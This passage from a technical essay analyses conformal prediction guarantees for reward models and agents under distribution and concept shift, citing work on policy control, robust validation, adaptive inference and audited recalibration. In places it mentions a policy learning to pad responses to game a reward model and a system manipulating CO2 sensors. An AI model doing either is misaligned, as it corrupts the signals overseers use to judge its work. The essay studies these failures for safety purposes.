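The three features can also miss a change that affects coverage. Suppose the model gives the correct answer in 40% of its samples on two sets of questions. On the first set, its other answers are all different, so the correct answer is the most common and has a low nonconformity score. On the second, it repeats one wrong answer so often that the correct answer is only the second most common and its score is above 0.6. The solve rate, response lengths and wording could match across the two sets while coverage differs greatly.

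A distance based only on the questions couldn't bound a change in the labels, because the same questions could have different correct answers. The solve rate does contain some information about labels, but calculating it requires the correct answers, and a team that has those can measure coverage directly.

### Ratios between known policies

As in off-policy prediction, developers who replace one policy with another can calculate part of the likelihood ratio exactly. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to limit how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. X is a context and an action, such as a question and a response. Y is a loss, for example 1 if the action breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. The method chooses a policy whose expected loss should stay below a limit α, rather than constructing a reward interval.

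The method limits how much more likely the new policy can make any action. The policy that the developers deploy has probabilities proportional to

min(new policy's probability, β × safe policy's probability).

A small β gives a policy close to the safe one, and a large β gives the new policy. To choose β, the method weights the losses recorded under the safe policy by the ratio of each candidate policy's probabilities to the safe policy's. It also assumes the worst possible loss for the next action. It raises β step by step and stops before the weighted average loss exceeds α.

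Suppose the safe policy gives cautious answers 90% of the time and bold ones 10%. Cautious answers break a rule in 2% of cases and bold ones in 30%, so its overall rate is 4.8%. A new policy with 80% bold answers would break a rule 24.4% of the time. If the limit is 10% and the calibration set is very large, the method sets β to 0.8. The deployed policy then gives bold answers 29% of the time and breaks a rule in exactly 10% of cases.

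This calculation is valid only if the 2% and 30% stay the same. If users start asking questions for which bold answers break a rule 60% of the time, the overall rate rises to 18.6%, although the policies and their ratio haven't changed. Prinster and colleagues state that they assume a stationary environment and stable contexts.

Their theorem allows the expected loss to exceed α by a term that depends on how much β would change if one calibration case were different. The theorem also requires exact weights, but the algorithm they run uses approximate ones.

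In one experiment, a language model proposed sequences in a synthetic version of protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules. With control, the share that broke them tracked the chosen limit, and moderate limits led to slightly better designs because the model wasted fewer attempts. The experiment checked the method against true outcomes after a real change of policy. But the experimenters fixed the design rules in advance, so whether a given sequence was allowed never changed. Like the airfoil experiment, this one can't test a change in P(Y|X).

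### Do learned preferences transfer?

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from a smaller model's labels. This imitates people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They tested reward models on preferences collected in different ways, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. X is a prompt with two responses, and Y is which response the dataset marks as better.

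They also trained large models on the original labels, which separates the difficulty of transfer from the effect of poor labels. The table shows how often one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, chose the preferred response on the helpfulness datasets.

| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
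| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Every model did best on the kind of data it was trained on. Across six datasets and two model families, training on a different dataset from the test dataset lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on average. Training on a small model's labels lowered it by a further 0.2 to 2.8 points, depending on the method. In a bad case, a model trained on a small model's labels for HelpSteer3 was right 75.7% of the time on that dataset but only 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, where guessing would be right half the time. A method that keeps the model's internal representations close to their original state raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful to 61.2%, about the same as training on the original HelpSteer3 labels.

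Some preferences did transfer. A Llama model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data was right 92.6% of the time on PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, compared with 89.3% for one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not separate concept shift, a change in P(Y|X), from a change in inputs. The datasets differ in labelling, since HelpSteer3 collects graded preferences from several people while UltraFeedback uses ratings by GPT-4. Their inputs also differ. Preferred responses average 56 tokens (short pieces of text) in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3, and a model could fail on unfamiliar responses even if everyone agreed on what makes a response good. To isolate a change in P(Y|X), different groups of raters would have to label the same pairs.

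The study measures accuracy, not coverage. If each prediction set contained only the model's choice, coverage would equal accuracy, falling from 79% on HelpSteer3 to 61% on Anthropic Helpful. A conformal set could include both responses when the model is unsure, which would preserve coverage if the model became less sure on unfamiliar data. The accuracies don't show whether the model becomes less sure.

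### Optimisation changes what a score means

The shift between datasets happens independently of the reward model. Training a policy against the reward model creates another kind of shift, because the policy learns to produce outputs that score highly. How the optimisation works determines whether this changes the relation between the score and the true reward.

The simplest way to optimise for a score is to generate n responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. For a given prompt, this doesn't change the relation between the score and the true reward, because the selection uses only the score. A selected response with a score of 8 has the same distribution of true rewards as any other response to that prompt with a score of 8. High scores become more common, which is a covariate shift if we treat the score as the input.

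Weighting can correct for the shift caused by choosing the highest-scoring of n responses, but it reduces the effective sample size. If F(r) is the share of ordinary responses that score below r, and there are no ties, the likelihood ratio for the chosen response is n × F(r)^(n−1). The average of its square over ordinary responses is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, and the effective sample size is the number of calibration responses divided by this average. With 1,000 calibration responses, the effective sample size is therefore about 121 for the best of 16 and about 20 for the best of 100.

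Training the policy can change the relation between scores and true rewards, because it changes how responses earn their scores. Suppose that among calibration responses that score 8, 95% are useful and have a true reward of 8, while the other 5% are padded and have a true reward of 3. An interval from 7 to 9 covers 95% of these true rewards. If the policy learns to score well by padding, padded responses might make up 60% of those that score 8. The average true reward at that score would then fall from 7.75 to 5, and the interval's coverage would fall to 40%. If the overall distribution of scores hasn't changed, the likelihood ratio of the score is 1 everywhere, so weighting doesn't change the interval.

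Recording whether a response is padded would turn this back into a covariate shift, as with the screen in the happy-people example. But developers would need to know about padding in advance, and the policy may learn a trick that never appeared in the calibration data.

Le and colleagues recently tested mild selection against a reward model. They used Llama reward models to pick the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts and compared the picks with the dataset's own ratings. Models trained on UltraFeedback picked the top-rated response 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 44% to 49% for models trained on the two other helpfulness datasets and 25% for random choice. The policy that writes the responses doesn't change in this test, so it can't show how the true reward at a given score falls as training continues.

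## What guarantees remain when the relation between input and reward may change?

A label-free method that must allow for any change in P(Y|X) can do no better than return about 90% of all labels. A useful guarantee therefore requires something more, such as a limit on how much the relation has changed, feedback after each decision, or some labelled cases from the new setting. An agent that uses reward intervals to choose between actions must also account for the effect of that choice, because choosing actions by their intervals can ruin coverage even when nothing has shifted.

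### A limit on the size of the change

*Robust Validation* assumes that the target distribution lies within some distance ρ of the source, in an unknown direction. The threshold is then chosen to give 90% coverage on the worst distribution within that distance. Although there are infinitely many distributions to consider, finding the threshold reduces to a problem with a single unknown.

Suppose a threshold covers a share β of source cases and a share z of target cases. Recording only whether each set contains its label discards information, which can't increase the distance between source and target, so the distance between the yes-or-no distributions with probabilities β and z is also at most ρ. Let g(β) be the smallest z that this bound allows. The method sets β so that g(β) = 1 − α. The worst-case threshold is then an ordinary quantile of the calibration scores, at a raised level that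 depends on α, ρ and the measure of distance but not on the scores.

For total variation, z can be lower than β by at most ρ, so g(β) = max(0, β − ρ), a formula that *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) also gives. The raised level is 1 − α + ρ. Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the target average of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For yes-or-no distributions, the condition is

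z × ln(z/β) + (1 − z) × ln((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ.

Setting z to 0.9 and solving for β gives the level for 90% coverage. The threshold at level β is finite only if there are at least β/(1 − β) calibration cases.

| Measure of change | Allowance ρ | Calibration level | Fewest calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90% | 9 |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 95% | 19 |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 100% | No number is enough |
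| KL divergence | 0.01 | 93.7% | 15 |
| KL divergence | 0.05 | 96.9% | 31 |
| KL divergence | 0.2 | 99.45% | 181 |

A total variation allowance of 0.1 is enough to make the set include every label, because the change could consist entirely of new labels that the threshold misses. No finite KL allowance covers the doubled errors on task B, because the KL divergence is infinite without overlap for labels.

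### Weighting one shift and bounding the other

Applying a single allowance to inputs and labels together is wasteful. In the two-task example, the new mix of tasks alone has a KL divergence of 0.2 × ln(0.25) + 0.8 × ln(4) = 0.83. An allowance that large raises the level to 99.999% and requires more than 100,000 calibration cases. But if the team knows the likelihood ratio, weighting corrects this shift without any allowance.

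Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, therefore treat the two shifts separately. They weight the calibration scores by w(x), as in ordinary weighted conformal prediction, and then take the weighted quantile at the raised level β. The allowance ρ only has to cover the change in P(Y|X). The proof has three steps:

1. Imagine a target with the new inputs and the old labelling. By the weighted theorem, coverage there is at least β.
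2. At any input where the old labels would give coverage c, the new labels give at least g(c), by the yes-or-no argument above.
3. Because g is convex, the average of g(c) over target inputs is at least g of the average c. That average is at least β, so coverage is at least g(β) = 1 − α.

Ai and Ren require the change to be at most ρ at almost every input. The same proof works if the change is at most ρ on average over target inputs, because g is jointly convex in c and ρ.

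Suppose errors between 5 and 10 points become more common on task B, rising from 50% of B cases to 70%. The KL divergence for B is 0.08. With the correct weights but no allowance for this change, the large-sample threshold is 8.75 and coverage of the target falls from 90% to 86%. If the team allows for a KL divergence of up to 0.1, the level rises to 98.3% and the threshold to 9.8, which covers 97.7%. A threshold of 9.1 would have been enough for 90% coverage, but the team can't know this because a more harmful change of the same size would have moved more errors above the threshold.

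The allowance also makes errors in the estimated likelihood ratio weaken the guarantee more. At a KL allowance of 0.05, the same error lowers the guaranteed coverage about 1.8 times as much, so the poor classifier that earlier lowered it by 10 points would now lower it by 18. Ai and Ren offer a doubly robust version for cases where w is hard to estimate.

Ai and Ren tested their method on simulated data with 50 input variables, a shift in the inputs, and a change in P(Y|X) with a KL divergence of 0.01. Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction both fell short of 90% coverage. The joint method of *Robust Validation* often returned infinite intervals. Ai and Ren's method had almost exactly 90% coverage with an allowance of 0.01, and slightly more with larger allowances.

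The match at 0.01 is close partly because of how the simulation was designed. The simulated change made residuals (differences between labels and their true averages) more likely to exceed 1.86 in absolute value. About 93.7% of residuals are below this threshold in the source and 90% in the target, which are the two levels in the table's row for 0.01. The simulation therefore used essentially the worst change within the allowance. A typical change of the same size would reduce coverage less, leaving it above 90%.

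The results on three real or partly real datasets were similar, with a coverage target of 80%:

- Predicting whether people in South Dakota earn more than $50,000, using census data from New York.
- Predicting how willing people are to share headlines about COVID-19, using an earlier study to predict the results of its replication.
- Predicting students' outcomes after a lesson on learning, using partly synthetic data. Ai and Ren created a concept shift here by hiding two variables that affect the outcome, much as a reward model might not see part of a situation.

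In all three, weighting alone left coverage below 80%, while a wide range of allowances brought it to about 80%. The largest allowance tried was 0.04, which corresponds to calibrating at about the 90% level, so these changes in P(Y|X) were modest compared with the doubled errors in the two-task example.

### Where the allowance could come from

*Robust Validation* estimates ρ from the source data. It searches for the regions of the input space with the worst coverage, among those that contain at least a chosen share of source cases, and picks a ρ large enough to restore coverage there. The paper acknowledges that this is a heuristic, based on the idea that future data may shift as much as existing data already vary. The cases in these regions keep their old labels, so the search measures how much harm a covariate shift could do but gives no evidence that a change in the labels will be equally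 small.

Ai and Ren suggest using a few target labels to estimate an upper limit for ρ. However, 29 target labels are enough to set a new threshold directly, so estimating ρ is mainly useful when labels come from a similar setting but not the target itself. Underestimating ρ weakens the guarantee gradually. If a team allows for a KL divergence of 0.05 and the real change is 0.2, guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to about 81%.

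We can use unlabelled data to bound ρ if we know why the relation changes. Suppose each complete situation has a fixed true reward, and P(Y|Z) changes only because a feature U, missing from the reward model's input, has changed. By the same argument about discarded information, the change in P(Y|Z) can't exceed the change in P(U|Z). Developers could then record U for unlabelled cases in both settings and use the difference as ρ. In the happy-people example, if the share of screens among smiling scenes rises from 1% to 5%, the KL divergence is 0.04, which is a workable allowance. If it rises to 70%, the divergence is 2.6, and the reward model's input needs to include the screens.

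Without such knowledge, a team can still calculate how large ρ must be to change its decision. Ai and Ren suggest computing the prediction sets for a sequence of allowances. If an action remains acceptable up to a KL allowance of 0.2, the decision is fairly robust. If the action becomes unacceptable at 0.01, the decision depends almost entirely on the relation staying the same.

### Other descriptions of the change

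Total variation distance does not measure how far scores move. If every source score is a whole number and every target score is 0.01 higher, the total variation distance reaches its maximum of 1, although widening the intervals by 0.01 would restore coverage. The Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, is only 0.01.

*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) bounds the coverage gap using this distance and separates the effects of covariate shift and concept shift. Its algorithm reduces the covariate-shift part with likelihood-ratio weights and the concept-shift part by training a representation of the inputs that keeps the bound small. On six datasets, it reduced coverage gaps to 3.2%, and its prediction sets were on average 37% smaller than those of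 the worst-case approach. As with the earlier bounds, measuring the concept-shift part requires target labels.

Another option is to list the possible shifts in advance. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) guarantees approximate coverage for every group on a list, where membership can depend on both the input and the label. Groups can overlap, and a case can partly belong to a group. The method fits a threshold q(x, y) by quantile regression and includes label y in the prediction set if its score is at or below q(x, y). Coverage also holds approximately for any target distribution whose full likelihood ratio w(x, y) is a weighted sum of the group functions.

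For task B, the groups could be labels up to 5 points from the prediction and labels further away. With a very large calibration set, the 90% thresholds are 4.5 and 9.5, so the prediction set contains labels up to 4.5 points away and labels between 5 and 9.5 points away. It covers 90% of each group, and therefore 90% of B cases whether large errors make up 50% or 70% of them. The guarantee fails if errors exceed 10 or become more concentrated just above 9.5, because such changes are not on the list.

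With d group functions and n calibration cases, the coverage error scales roughly as √(d/n) times the largest likelihood ratio. Using more group functions covers more possible shifts but requires more calibration cases.

### Feedback after every decision

If the true label becomes known after each prediction, a system can correct itself without knowing anything about the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate α with a level α_t that changes after every case:

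α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size, which they set to 0.005. With a 90% target, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises α_t by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

The long-run error rate is close to α for any sequence of data, even if an adversary chooses every label. If α_t falls below 0, the set includes every label, so it can't miss and α_t rises again. If α_t goes above 1, the set is empty, so it misses and α_t falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. After T cases, α_t has moved by γ × (Tα − number of misses) in total. Since this movement is limited, the number of misses can't stray far from Tα. Gibbs and Candès obtain

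|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

If α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the right-hand side is 181/T. The bound then guarantees that the error rate is within about 18 percentage points of its target after 1,000 decisions, and within about 1 point after 18,000. A larger γ gives a tighter bound after the same number of decisions, but the sets then change size more erratically.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on daily stock-market volatility. With a fixed level, coverage over two-year windows sometimes fell far below 90%, as for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage stayed within the range expected from chance on all 12 stocks they examined. It also stayed near 90% when they predicted votes in about 3,000 US counties ordered by time zone, while the fixed method's coverage dipped whenever the time zone changed.

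The choice of score still mattered. When the stock-market errors were not divided by the predicted volatility, even the adaptive method's coverage swung widely, because the distribution of the scores changed much more over time.

The guarantee doesn't cover any particular decision. The method learns from its misses, so it can react to the first one only after it has happened. If it starts from α_1 = 0.1, its sets could miss 23 times in a row before they include every label. This hardly matters for a film recommendation, but if the first miss leads an agent to delete irreplaceable data, better coverage afterwards won't recover the data.

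Misses can also be concentrated where they matter most. If 5% of an agent's decisions involve novel situations and the intervals miss the true reward in all of them, the overall error rate can still be 10% if the intervals miss about 5% of the time elsewhere. The feedback also has to be the true reward. If a system manipulates the sensors that measure carbon dioxide, adaptive intervals will cover the manipulated readings at the promised rate.

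### Labels from the new setting

Recalibrating on target labels restores average coverage, but coverage can still be too low for the cases whose labels have changed. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use some of these target labels to find where the old model fails.

They split the labelled target cases in two. On the first part, they train an audit model to predict whether the old classifier's top answer is correct. This is often easier than learning the whole task again. They then use the second part for calibration, in one of two ways:

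- They combine the audit model's estimate with the old classifier's predictions and calibrate as usual. With two classes, if the old classifier picks class 1 and the audit model gives it a 70% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 70% and 30%.
- They group cases by the audit model's estimate, for example above and below 70%, and set thresholds so that coverage holds in every group.

As with any model, average coverage is valid even if the audit model is poor. The second version also guarantees coverage for groups based on the audit model's estimates. For groups based on the old classifier's true reliability, the guarantee falls by up to

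(1 + α) × (share of cases in the wrong group) / (share of cases in the group).

If 10% of target cases are truly unreliable and the audit model misclassifies 2% of all cases, the guarantee for the unreliable group can fall from 90% to as low as 68%.

One of their experiments is a pure concept shift. There are five classes, and in the source data the first of 100 features determines the label. In the target data the inputs have the same distribution, but the labels are completely random whenever the second feature is below 0.1, which affects 10% of cases. A classifier that had learned the old rule perfectly would still be right 90% + 10% × 20% = 92% of the time. Sets containing only its top answer would therefore meet the 90% coverage requirement overall, but would cover only 20% of the affected cases.

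With 200 to 5,000 labelled target cases, every method reached 90% average coverage, but ordinary recalibration covered the affected cases far less often. The audited methods covered many more of them, using larger sets mainly where the labels had become random. Retraining the classifier on the new labels also helped, but it made the sets unnecessarily large when labels were scarce.

The results were similar for images of possible tumours, where 10% of the target images came from a different hospital. Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation is the quality of the audit model, which is hard to train well with very few labels.

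Developers could audit a reward model to learn which kinds of responses it now judges wrongly. The guarantee applies to the setting where they collected the labels, so if the policy keeps training and finds a new way to earn high scores, they need new labels.

### Acting on the worst case

A cautious agent can judge an action by the lowest reward in the action's prediction set. The true reward is at least this high whenever the set contains it, so a set with 90% coverage gives a lower bound that is valid at least 90% of the time for a situation and action drawn from the distribution that the guarantee covers. Only overestimates can make this bound invalid, so developers can use the predicted reward minus the true reward as the nonconformity score. The lower bound is then the predicted reward minus the score's threshold.

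Acting on the worst case in a prediction set works when the set reflects what the agent doesn't know. In the happy-people example, the reward model that can detect screens but had no videos in its training data gives every video a worst case of 0, so the agent prefers scenes with real people, whose worst case is 1. The smile-only model gives both kinds of scene a worst case of 1, so using its worst case gives no protection.

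*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated vehicle. The vehicle's planner predicts where other vehicles will go and draws a conformal region around each predicted position. It accepts a plan only if the plan avoids a collision wherever the other vehicles are within those regions. To allow for shift, the planner generates calibration data for the traffic conditions it observes and widens the regions by a margin.

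The nonconformity score is the largest scaled prediction error over all vehicles, times and prediction horizons. A threshold on this score gives regions that contain all the vehicles' positions at once with a probability of at least 90%. When they do, every acceptable plan is safe, so the planner can use the regions to choose any of them.

In ten simulated environments with two other vehicles, calibration on the original traffic led to frequent safety violations when the planner fixed its whole route at the start. With the wider regions, safety was nearly perfect and coverage met its 90% target. The theorem assumes that the planner can always find an acceptable plan and that the margin is large enough. Rahaman and colleagues estimate the margin from test data or, if they have no data for the new traffic conditions, from similar conditions. They leave for future work the case where other vehicles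 respond to the planner's behaviour.

### Choosing among actions

Separate prediction sets for each action don't provide this joint guarantee. Suppose an agent has 10 possible actions with the same true reward, and each action's lower bound independently has a 10% chance of being too high. If all the intervals have the same width and the agent picks the action with the highest lower bound, it picks the one whose reward the model overestimates most. The chosen bound is therefore too high whenever any of the 10 is, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and is almost certain with 100 actions.

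The effect is smaller if some actions are clearly better than others, or if the errors tend to occur together. One rare kind of mistake can also make it severe. Suppose 5% of a language model's responses are padded, and the reward model overestimates them so much that their lower bounds are invalid and higher than those of all useful responses. If all other bounds are valid, a randomly chosen response has a valid bound 95% of the time. But 16 responses include at least one padded response with probability 56%, so if the response with the highest lower bound is chosen, its bound is valid only 44% of the time.

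In both examples, the agent chooses its action instead of drawing one at random. The relation between actions and rewards is the same as in calibration, so neither example involves concept shift.

The simplest correction is the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. With m actions, the developers can calibrate each lower bound at level 1 − α/m. All m bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − α, regardless of how the errors depend on each other or how the agent chooses. When they all hold, the chosen action's true reward is at least its lower bound. If the agent chooses the action with the highest lower bound, that reward is also at least the lower bound of every other action, including a safe default.

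For 10 actions and 90% coverage, each bound must be set at the 99% level, which requires at least 99 calibration cases. For 100 actions, each bound requires at least 999. A long series of decisions needs a further correction if all of them are to be safe.

The approach of Rahaman and colleagues suggests that the developers could instead label all 10 actions in each calibration situation and use the largest overestimate as that situation's score. Nine situations, or 90 labels, are then enough for a finite threshold at the 90% level. This threshold can also be lower than the one from the union bound if the errors tend to occur together.

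Concept shift undermines both corrections. The union bound correction lowers the error rate that calibration allows for each action, but it doesn't reduce the additional errors from a changed relation. Suppose the relation changes by a total variation distance of 0.05 for each of 10 actions. At the 99% level, each bound can fail with probability up to 1% + 5% = 6%, so the union bound guarantees only that the chance of any failure is at most 60%. Calibrating at the 99.9% level lowers this limit to 51%, and further calibration on source data cannot bring it below 50%.

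The developers could include an allowance for the change, but the number of calibration cases required grows quickly. With a KL allowance of 0.05, a single action needs at least 31 calibration cases for 90% coverage. With 10 actions, each bound needs 99% coverage in the worst case, which raises the calibration level to 99.9975% and the minimum to about 40,000 cases. The assumption behind the allowance also becomes harder to defend, because an agent that searches for high lower bounds will tend to find the actions whose rewards have fallen most without a corresponding fall in the model's predictions.

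A set of candidate reward *functions* avoids the problem of separate errors. If the true function is in the set, the lowest value that any candidate gives an action is a lower bound on that action's true value, and this holds for all actions at once. Suppose one candidate counts happy people whether real or simulated, and another counts only real ones. A plan that makes 10 real people happy has a worst-case value of 10, while a plan that makes 6 real people and 20 simulated people happy has a worst-case value of 6, so the agent chooses the first.

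Concept extrapolation could supply the list of candidate reward functions, but conformal prediction doesn't give the probability that the true one is on it. The candidates also need a common zero point, which human comparisons don't supply. The choice of zero can change which plan has the best worst-case reward. One solution is to measure each candidate's reward relative to the same default action.

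Developers can also calibrate on the actions that the agent chooses. They let it choose actions in the new setting, have people rate them, and set the threshold from those ratings. The target distribution then reflects how the agent chooses, so the guarantee applies to chosen actions without a union bound. This is simplest when all intervals have the same width, because the agent then chooses the action with the highest predicted reward regardless of the threshold. For irreversible actions, people have to rate the chosen actions before the agent carries them out, which works only if they can judge an action from its description.
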